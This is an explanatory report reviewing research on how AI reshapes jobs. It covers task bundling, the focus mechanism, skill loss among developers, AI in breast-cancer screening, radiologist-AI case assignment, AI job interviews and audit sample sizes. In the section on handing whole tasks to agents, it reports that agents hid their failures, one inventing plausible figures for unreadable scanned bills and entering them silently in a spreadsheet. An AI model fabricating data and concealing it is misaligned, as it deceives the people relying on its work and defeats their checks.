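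Suppose two people each spend two hours on a report, and the handoff between them takes another half-hour. If AI makes their work ten times faster but leaves the handoff unchanged, the total falls from 4.5 hours to 0.9, a speedup of 5×. If one person could do the whole job, the handoff would disappear and the speedup would be about 11×.

Firms put up with handoffs because giving one person the whole job can cost more. In the model, a job's wage depends on all the skills it requires, and the firm pays that wage for every minute, including the minutes spent on simple work:

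labour cost of a job = total skill required × (time on its steps + time to hand over)

A university pays a professor's wage for wiping the board, which almost anyone could do. Hiring someone cheaper to do it would save on wages, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found that person and explained the task.

An example from an earlier version of the paper shows how AI can change this balance. One step requires two units of skill and four of time, and the next requires four units of skill and two of time. The handoff between them takes five units of time. One worker doing both steps would cost (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36. Two specialists would cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, so the firm splits the work despite the long handoff. If AI reduces each step to two units of skill and two of time, one worker would cost 16 and two would cost 18. It is then cheaper for the firm to combine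 the jobs, which removes the handoff.

AI could instead make handoffs easier, which would favour dividing the work further. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. That depends on how much AI reduces the skill each step requires and the time each handoff takes, and they didn't measure either in their tests.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models the same trade-off with a different rule for wages. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so adding easier tasks to the job means paying expert wages for them. Giving those tasks to someone else avoids this, but that person must then reconstruct the earlier work. AI that reduces this loss of context can change how firms group tasks into jobs, even if it automates none of them. For example, a tool could record why an analyst excluded certain data and pass the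 reasons on to the person who writes the report. People would still do both tasks, but the firm would lose less time when it split them between two people.

When AI automates a task, Gans's model implies that the effect on the job depends on what people must know to work with the machine. If anyone can work with its standard inputs and outputs, the job's remaining tasks can be divided among different people. But a person who knows the surrounding work may take on more tasks if running the machine requires that knowledge.

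In Gans's model, gradual improvements in technology can noticeably shift which tasks belong to which job, but moving these boundaries adds little extra saving. Firms have already set them where the costs of expensive time and lost context balance, so moving them slightly barely changes total cost. Larger reorganisations happen when machines get standard interfaces or the number of separate jobs changes.

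Some tasks are also hard to separate. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that in occupations where firms can't reassign tasks independently, AI improves the worker's performance but doesn't remove the worker from the job.

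## How automating one step changes the worker's other steps

Automating one step of a job can change how the worker does the others. Amdahl's law leaves this out by assuming that human steps take the same time and turn out equally well whoever does the rest of the work. In an example from Gans, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can give more care to strategy but may know less about what the documents contain. Because the extra time improves the remaining work while the missing knowledge makes it harder, automating a step can be worth more or less than the hours that step used to take.

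### Time freed for the remaining steps

The case for a larger gain starts from Kremer's O-ring model, in which the qualities of all the steps multiply. The quality of a step, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after someone has done that step. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, the formula for n steps is:

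expected value = maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the total value is the product of each step's quality, ten steps at 0.95 leave 60% of the full value, while ten steps at 0.99 leave 90%. Making one step 10% better raises the total by 10%, which is a larger absolute gain when the other steps are already good.

Kremer took each worker's quality as given. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb instead assume that one worker divides a fixed amount of time between steps and does each step better with more time. When a machine takes over a step, the worker can spend longer on the others, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

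Suppose a job has two steps, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one step at a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend the whole day on the other step and reach a quality of 1, so output is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Output rises by 20% even though the machine is worse at its step than the worker was. Any machine with a quality above 0.25, half the worker's former quality, would raise output.

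The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the general case. If machines of quality θ (theta) take k of the n steps, output rises when:

θ^k × (T/(n − k))^(n − k) > (T/n)^n

Here T is the quality the worker would reach by spending all the available time on one step. In a ten-step job, a machine that takes over one step needs about 39% of the worker's former quality on that step to keep the quality of the whole job the same, because the worker can spend 11% more time on each of the other nine steps and those nine improvements multiply.

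These low thresholds depend on the worker having a lot of room to improve. Someone who already achieves a quality of 0.9 on both steps of a two-step job produces 0.81. The other step can't go above 1 however much time the machine frees, so the machine needs a quality of at least 0.81 to match that output, which is only slightly below the worker's 0.9. If the remaining step is a signature that takes a minute, extra time adds nothing.

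#### Machines that pay off only together

Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several steps at once to benefit. For example, in an invented job with three steps, a perfect product is worth $10,000, and each machine costs $1,000 and has a quality of 0.5. As before, the worker's quality on a step equals the share of the day spent on it.

| Steps done by machines | Quality of the product | Value | Value minus cost of machines |
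|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | $370 | $370 |
| One | 0.125 | $1,250 | $250 |
| Two | 0.25 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Three | 0.125 | $1,250 | −$1,750 |

Adding the first machine loses the firm $120, but adding the second then gains it $250. A manager who tested each machine separately would reject both. Even when machines improve gradually, the firm goes straight from buying none at a quality just below 0.49 to buying two just above it.

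But bundled adoption isn't the normal case in the model, because it happens only when a machine costs between about $880 and $1,065, a fairly narrow range. Below that range, the first machine pays for itself. Above it, even the pair isn't worth buying.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives another reason for sudden adoption. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a step. The firm can stop paying the worker if that is the last step a person does, but not if 19 others remain. Firms therefore have the most to gain from automating jobs with few steps. The essay's example is long-haul trucking, where driving is most of the job.

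#### Income from the steps that remain

Partial automation can raise what a worker earns, because a better machine makes the worker's step more valuable. In the two-step job, the product is worth nothing if nobody does the second step. The worker's presence is worth 0.25 without a machine, 0.30 when a machine of quality 0.3 does the first step, and 0.80 when the machine's quality is 0.8.

This changes if the same machine can also do the second step. Two machines would produce θ², so the worker adds only θ − θ², which is 0.21 when θ is 0.3, 0.25 when it is 0.5, 0.16 when it is 0.8, and nothing when the machine is perfect. If we ignore the cost of the machines, the worker never adds more than the original 0.25. Gans acknowledges that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible alternative. The optimistic result therefore needs a step that AI does much worse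 than people, not just one the firm hasn't automated yet. Demand also matters, because a firm that can't sell the extra output may employ fewer people.

#### Where the time goes

The focus mechanism also requires the worker to spend the freed time on the remaining step. If the machine's quality is 0.3, output falls below 0.25 unless the worker spends at least 83% of the day on that step. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 80 minutes for everything else, including checking the machine's work.

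Workers may prefer to spend the time automation saves on other tasks. In *But I Like Doing This!* (2026), Gans models people who choose to put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. An engineer who no longer has to write documentation might spend the afternoon refining a favourite tool. The firm can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop people from doing more of the ones they like, and payroll records would not change.

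*Automation Enables Specialization* provides the best direct evidence that people do a step faster when relieved of another. It reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and collect the payment. The faster they scanned, the longer they took to collect payment. Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster when the researchers rotated them into a scanning-only job. Neither differences between customers nor practice on the job explained the gain.

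The result is fairly clean because the same people worked under both arrangements. But scanning is an easy case, because a cashier doesn't need to know how the last customer paid in order to scan the next basket, and doesn't have to check anyone else's work. The study also measured speed, while Gans and Goldfarb's argument is about quality. For AI, the closest evidence is Zeinali and colleagues' experiment on office tasks, in which quality appeared to rise, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of extra time from that of good AI drafts.

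### Steps that get harder

In Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so when AI takes over a task, the worker loses practice that helped with the others. These learning spillovers may also explain why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of buying each task separately.

The gain for Trammell's programmer depends on how much longer it takes to debug unfamiliar code. The table assumes a ten-hour job, split evenly between coding and debugging, and AI that writes the code instantly.

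| Time to debug the AI's code, compared with one's own | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 hours | 2× |
| 1.25 times as long | 6.25 hours | 1.6× |
| 1.5 times as long | 7.5 hours | 1.33× |
| Twice as long | 10 hours | 1× |
| Three times as long | 15 hours | 0.67× |

If debugging takes more than twice as long, the programmer should go back to writing the code by hand, so output doesn't fall in Trammell's model. In practice, people may not notice that they are losing time, as happened in METR's first trial with developers.

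The break-even point depends on how much of the job AI takes over. If coding takes 80% of the time, debugging could take up to five times as long before the gain disappeared, but if coding takes only 20%, a 25% increase in debugging time is enough to cancel it.

Automating a second task can bring a large gain even when automating the first saved no time. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of four hours of coding, four of debugging and two of talking to customers. If AI writes the code and debugging takes twice as long because the programmer doesn't know the code, the job still takes ten hours. If AI also does the debugging, only the two hours with customers remain, a speedup of 5×. Trammell expects even larger gains if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

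Workers in this model also keep doing some tasks that AI could do. A programmer might write the most intricate part of a program by hand so they can repair it later. Low use of AI for a task therefore does not prove that AI does the task badly.

Automating the programming could also lengthen the two hours spent with customers, if writing the program is how the programmer learns which questions to ask them. The fivefold gain requires AI to take over every task in the cluster, and it isn't obvious in advance which tasks belong to it.

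### Shen and Tamkin's experiment

When Trammell described the idea on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that a new experiment found "basically just that". The experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio, without AI, that covered debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

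Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. It is statistically significant. Developers with AI finished in roughly 23 minutes, compared with 25 for those without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which fits Trammell's example. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. But they didn't plan the comparison of question types in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

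The experiment supports Trammell's premise that writing code teaches people something they need for debugging it. It doesn't show that the loss is large enough to cancel the time saved, because nobody timed the developers as they debugged, and quiz scores can't be converted into hours. If, for illustration, scoring 50% instead of 67% meant debugging at three-quarters of the speed, Trammell's programmer would still save a third of the day.

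The lack of a clear time saving is also a less reliable result than the lower quiz scores. Four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it, so the average times probably understate AI's advantage. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were significantly faster and also did much worse on the quiz. Many of those without AI had struggled with Python details unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about these for the main study. The hints made the study a better test of learning but also removed some of the work that AI had been speeding up.

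#### Differences between ways of using AI

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the developers with AI by how they had used it.

| How developers used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
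| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Developers who only asked the AI about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but scored 26 points higher on the quiz, about as well as the developers without AI. If the effect is real, developers can keep most of the understanding with very little extra time.

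The way developers used the assistant may not explain the differences in their speed and scores. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The slowest and lowest-scoring group may have asked AI for repeated fixes because they were already lost.

Some developers spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the AI, which helps explain why it saved so little time. Coding agents require much less of this writing. Shen and Tamkin expect people who use agents to save more time but learn even less, because writing a careful question also makes them think about the problem.

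### Later evidence on learning and understanding

Experiments on other subjects have not settled how AI affects what people can do without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several with conflicting results:

| Experiment | Participants | Result without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 across several trials | Worse by about 0.42 standard deviations |
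| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Test scores better by 0.27 standard deviations |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school students in the whole trial | Mathematics exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | The same trial | No detectable difference |

In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked AI for solutions. Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had AI generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. These results match the pattern among the developers Shen and Tamkin studied, and they have the same weakness, because participants chose for themselves how to use AI.

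Bastani and colleagues' trial is more convincing on this point because they assigned the type of chatbot at random. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group on practice problems while they had it, but worse in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about as well as the comparison group in the exam. Fan adds that this suggests, but doesn't establish, that a different design avoids the harm. The trial also didn't record how much of the thinking students did themselves.

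These studies are mostly of people learning a subject. Trammell's programmer may already be an expert who just doesn't know one program. An expert can fix that by reading the code for an hour, which is less time than a beginner would need to learn to debug. Evidence about students is therefore more relevant to junior staff, and to the supply of competent reviewers in a few years, than to how long an experienced developer needs to fix a bug today.

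Participants in Balepur and colleagues' trial had to extend their own program without the agent, so the trial comes closer to testing familiarity with a particular program. However, these participants were also students.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) helps rule out a simpler explanation, that code written with AI is harder to work with. In this experiment, 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, extended programs that other people had written with or without AI. The participants worked without AI, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long they took or in the quality of the result. Because everyone worked on someone else's code, the experiment can't show how much harder it is to extend code one didn't write. It does suggest that developers who struggle with AI's code might struggle about as much with a colleague's.

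*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers about their ordinary work with and without AI, and the results are mixed. With AI, respondents reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do, which fits Trammell's account. They also reported less deep focus and more switching between tasks, which is the opposite of what the focus mechanism implies. Their ratings for finding and fixing bugs were nearly the same with and without AI. If unfamiliar code regularly doubled debugging time, those ratings would probably have differed, though they are a crude measure of such a change.

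### Handing over a step or the whole task

A person who gives AI one step still works on the others. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with giving AI the whole task. The researchers hired 48 freelancers with relevant professional experience, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and software recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes.

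People who used AI for particular steps, such as getting ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI, while those who relied on it for the entire task were 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues call the latter automation, but this report calls it partial automation because these people still reviewed and corrected the results.

The two arrangements also changed the work to very different degrees. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the steps of one person's workflow matched another's. Workflows of people without AI matched each other by 84.0%. They matched the workflows of people who used AI for single steps by 76.8%, and those of people who handed over the task by only 40.3%. People who handed over the task spent their time navigating files, communicating with the AI, and reviewing and debugging its programs.

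This is limited support for Trammell because it comes from very few people. Only 24.5% of the workflows involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, so roughly nine people used AI for single steps and three handed over everything. They also weren't assigned to these groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over everything, so they might have been slow without AI too. Their other explanation is that verifying and correcting AI's work often took longer than doing the task by hand.

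The recordings help explain why that checking takes so long. People who build something by hand, for instance by arranging slides on screen, check each part as they make it, while those who produce it through a program have to open the result and look. AI drafts also have to be checked afterward, and the agents Wang and colleagues tested hid their failures. One that couldn't read the figures in scanned bills invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Someone who had typed in even a few of the bills would have been more likely to notice.

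Wang and colleagues also tried giving each step of a task to the person or the agent, whichever was better at it. The Manus agent had failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. This was a single demonstration with a 2025 agent, on a task chosen because the agent had failed it, but it shows that a human step can add little time when it comes first and the person doesn't need to understand what follows.

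### What decides between the two effects

The two-step job can include both effects. Suppose the worker is less productive on the remaining step because they didn't do the other one. The table shows how much productivity the worker can lose on that step before automation stops raising output.

| Quality of the machine on its step | Loss of productivity on the other step that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
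| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 (as good as the worker was) | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 75% |

When the machine is exactly as good as the worker was, the worker can lose half their productivity on the remaining step before automation stops helping, which is also Trammell's break-even point. The better the machine, the more familiarity the worker can lose before reaching that point, so the same loss of understanding that made AI useless for a task in 2025 might only reduce the gain now. The worker can lose less if they were already close to perfect, because the freed time then improves the remaining step less.

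The effect also depends on the kind of job. Freed time should help most when the remaining step benefits from more attention and requires little knowledge of the automated one. For example, software that handles a manager's scheduling can leave more time for a difficult negotiation. Losing familiarity with the automated step should matter most when the worker has to judge or repair what the AI produced. Many of the steps people keep, such as debugging and approval, are of this kind, so Trammell's effect is a serious possibility in software, although nobody has measured its size there.

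An experiment could measure fairly directly how much writing code helps a developer debug it later. Developers would fix planted bugs in programs of similar difficulty, some written by themselves, some by a colleague and some by AI. Comparing how well they debug their own code and the colleague's would measure this benefit, and comparing the colleague's code with the AI's would show whether AI code is harder to repair. Repeating the test after several months of heavy AI use would show whether debugging skill itself had declined, which a one-afternoon experiment can't detect.

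To measure the benefits of freed time, Gans recommends recording how long workers spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, along with the quality of their work on the tasks they keep. Total hours wouldn't be enough. One consultant might spend a freed afternoon improving the advice, while another spends it working out what the AI's analysis means. Both would appear to have saved no time, but only the first consultant's client would get better advice.

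## Taking the person out of some cases or redesigning the workflow

Someone who checks everything AI produces spends time on the easy cases too. A firm can instead let AI finish the cases it handles reliably and give people the rest. Meta's RADAR system already does this with low-risk code changes.

Suppose a claims office handles 100 cases a day and each takes a person ten minutes. If AI saves 20% of the time on every case, human time falls from 1,000 minutes to 800. If AI instead closes 60 of the cases without human review, human time falls to 400 minutes. To match that, a tool that helps with every case would have to cut the time per case from ten minutes to four.

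However, the cases AI can close are usually the easy ones. The office saves only the time those cases used to take, and their share of the total time may be much smaller than their share of the caseload. If the 60 easy cases take five minutes each and the 40 hard ones take 17.5, the total is still 1,000 minutes, but closing the easy ones saves only 300. If someone also has to spend a minute on each of the 100 cases deciding where it should go, the saving drops to 200 minutes, the same as with the tool that helps with everything.

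The office therefore needs a way to identify the cases that need a person without much extra work. If an AI model is right 95% of the time but equally confident about every answer, the office can't use its confidence to pick out those cases.

### Fewer readings in breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening offers the best test of this approach. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram, so researchers can compare arrangements with two, one or no human readings. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, describes three ways to add AI to double reading. AI can replace the second reader, decide how many people read each mammogram, or mark suspicious areas for both readers, which doesn't by itself reduce the number of readings.

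The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to mark suspicious areas and to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with an AI risk score of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found.

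Two other studies went further in replacing readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as the second reader on past mammograms from two London centres. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without any human reading, while two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. Allegretto summarises the results in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

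| Study | Change in human reading | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Women recalled for more tests, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 44.2% fewer readings | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| London | 50% fewer readings | 7.8 and 7.6 | 3.9% and 4.2% |
| Spain | 63.6% less reading work | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% |

In MASAI, a person still looked at every mammogram, so the number of readings could fall by only about half. The trial came close to that limit, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group. The Spanish study cut readings by more than half because radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms.

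#### Cancers found and missed in MASAI

Radiologists in the MASAI trial found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, most of them small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the gain was not yet statistically significant in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women.

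The AI group had more detections but only slightly more false alarms, with 772 against 765 in the other group. DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* reports that radiologists held 65 more consensus meetings in the AI group, which is little extra work compared with 48,444 fewer readings.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers set out to rule out an increase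 of more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range includes no change, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Those rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the remaining difference may be cancers that standard screening would have caught at the next round, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two.

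MASAI is still strong evidence against the claim that AI adds little while people remain involved. Human readings fell by almost half even though a person made the decision in every case. But the trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks on the images and how much from choosing which mammograms got a second reading. It also counted readings rather than minutes, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

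#### More disagreements to resolve

The London study shows how removing one human step can add work to another. When the two readers disagree, a pair of people decides whether to recall the woman, a process called arbitration. One of the two centres also arbitrates cases in which both readers want a recall. With AI as the second reader, arbitrations rose 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements.

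Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration took five times as long as a single reading. Applying that ratio to their published totals gives about 34%. AI also couldn't process 8.7% of the original cases, for example because a woman had breast implants, and two people would still have to read most of those. The saving in time is therefore closer to a third, even though the number of readings falls by about half.

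Arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer from unnecessary tests, compared with recalling everyone whom either the first reader or AI had flagged. But the arbitrators also rejected 93 cases in which AI had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Most of these cancers had originally been found later, between rounds or at the next screening. The arbitrators had some reason to distrust AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, but in another 24 it had marked only the cancer.

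After arbitration, AI and the first reader together did about as well as two human readers. The study used old cases, and nobody's care depended on the answer. Google, which made the AI, employs several of the researchers. Live screening could give different results if arbitrators become more cautious or learn when to trust AI.

#### Mammograms that nobody reads

The Spanish arrangement is most like the claims office, because AI closes about two-thirds of the cases alone. Radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women but recalled seven more women per 1,000. The 63.6% fall in reading work doesn't include the further tests that each recall requires. Detection and recalls rose with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, both stayed about the same and reading work fell by a similar amount.

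Allegretto's figures don't include interval cancers. Interval cancers matter more here than in MASAI, because no human reader can catch a cancer that AI misses, and it may not be found until the woman has symptoms.

### Why AI predictions didn't help radiologists on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether showing AI's answer to a person in every case is safer than letting AI decide some cases alone. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of the conditions.

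The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own estimates towards them, but were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so people had useful information to add.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt their performance when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

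One mistake was giving AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and AI adds independent evidence that is eight times as likely in a patient without the disease as in one with it. The estimate should then fall to about 3%. In the model that best fitted the experiment, radiologists gave AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which would leave the estimate near 13%.

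The radiologists also treated AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while AI analyses the same shadow and gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual rate, the radiologist may take it as further evidence of disease and raise their estimate. But they have already counted the shadow, so AI's lower figure may be a reason to reduce their estimate. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the two predictions as independent implied an adjustment in the wrong direction.

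#### Assigning each case to a person or to AI

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign cases based on the AI's prediction for each one. A case could go to AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis and valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case.

Assuming a missed diagnosis was very costly, the best rule for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, sent 51% of cases to radiologists, who worked without AI in most of them. AI decided the other 49% alone. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, this rule reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per case, about half the cost of radiologists' time. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, AI would decide almost every case.

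Dividing the cases between AI and people works better here because AI is most accurate when its confidence is high, and people are more accurate than AI when its confidence is low. Showing people the AI's prediction in those low-confidence cases makes them less accurate.

Nobody has tested this rule in patient care. It considers one condition at a time, while an X-ray may show several, and radiologists might read differently if they knew that AI had already taken the clear cases. The experiment also used an older image classifier that gave only probabilities. A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's probability would be more accurate than either alone and would use AI's help in many more cases, so training or a better display could change the best division of work. MASAI's radiologists saw marks on the image itself, which may be easier to use than a probability,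 but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Interviews by AI and decisions by people

A firm can also take the person out of one step in every case but leave the decision to them. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this in recruitment for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

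*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers 53,660 of the experiment's 67,056 applications because it leaves out applicants who could choose their interviewer. Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer than those with a human interviewer. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Those hired were no less productive, so recruiters don't seem to have simply lowered their standards.

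Most recruiters had expected AI to do no better than people. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that AI improved the decisions by making the interviews more consistent. When recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the apparent difference between two applicants comes from their interviewers. AI covered the topics more evenly while still responding to each applicant, and its transcripts contained more information relevant to the decision.

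The effect on recruiters' time is less certain. They took about twice as long to review interviews conducted by AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the change saves time only if the interview used to take longer than its review. If a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes on an interview and five reviewing it, AI would reduce the total from 25 minutes to ten. If the review already took 20 minutes, doubling it would cancel the saving.

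About 7% of AI interviews had technical problems, and some applicants refused to talk to AI. The experiment involved only one recruitment firm and one kind of job. Jabarian, quoted by Chicago Booth, thinks voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many applicants, where small differences between interviewers add up. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that AI can improve the final result while people still make every decision.

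### The cost of the last points of accuracy

Even if AI could learn to handle every case, a firm might do better to leave some to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI improves with more data, computing power and larger models, but each extra dollar improves it less. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy did. The firm should stop improving the AI when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves.

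In a hypothetical example, a task costs a firm $1 million in labour. Spending $1,000 on AI leaves 20% of the work to people, and each time the firm halves that share, it must spend ten times as much on AI.

| Spending on AI | Work left to people | Total cost for one firm | Total cost for 100 firms sharing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | $201,000 | $20.0 million |
| $10,000 | 10% | $110,000 | $10.0 million |
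| $100,000 | 5% | $150,000 | $5.1 million |
| $1 million | 2.5% | $1.03 million | $3.5 million |
| $10 million | 1.25% | $10.0 million | $11.3 million |

For a single firm, improving the AI stops being worthwhile once people do only 10% of the work. Halving that share again would save $50,000 in labour but cost another $90,000. If 100 such firms share the AI and its cost, improving it is worthwhile until people do only 2.5% of the work.

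Li and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this reasoning to 420 tasks that involve interpreting images. They combined measured costs of training image models with a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurately each task must be done. They then estimated how much uncertainty AI would leave for people to resolve, and how long that would take. If each firm developed its own AI, the work worth automating would account for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings would come from tasks that people would still partly do. That 11% share would rise sharply if one system served the whole economy.

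The estimate covers only computer vision, so it isn't a forecast for office work. Li and colleagues argue that mixing human and AI work may often be cheapest, even in the long run. That follows from their cost curves, but people may be left with very few cases when one developer can spread the cost over millions of users, as developers of general-purpose models already do. Cheaper training would have a similar effect.

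### How many clean checks are enough

Before a firm stops checking a group of cases, it needs evidence that AI rarely gets them wrong. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in k randomly chosen cases is (1 − q)^k. When that chance is below 5%, a clean result is good evidence that the error rate is lower than q. Solving for k gives:

clean checks needed for 95% confidence = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

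| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Lijo applies this rule to the worker whose checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show that AI has reached that level, the worker must check 352 drafts and find no errors. At half an hour each, checking them takes 176 hours, which makes sense only if the office expects to handle many more drafts of the same kind.

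To allow for one error in the sample and still rule out a 1% error rate, the office would have to plan for about 470 checks instead of 299. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, the number of clean checks needed rises by a quarter. The sample must also come from the cases AI would close alone, since AI's error rate on other work may be different.

A new version of the AI may require a new audit. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, an older version of a mammography model gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but an update can also change which women are sent to a second reader at the same score.

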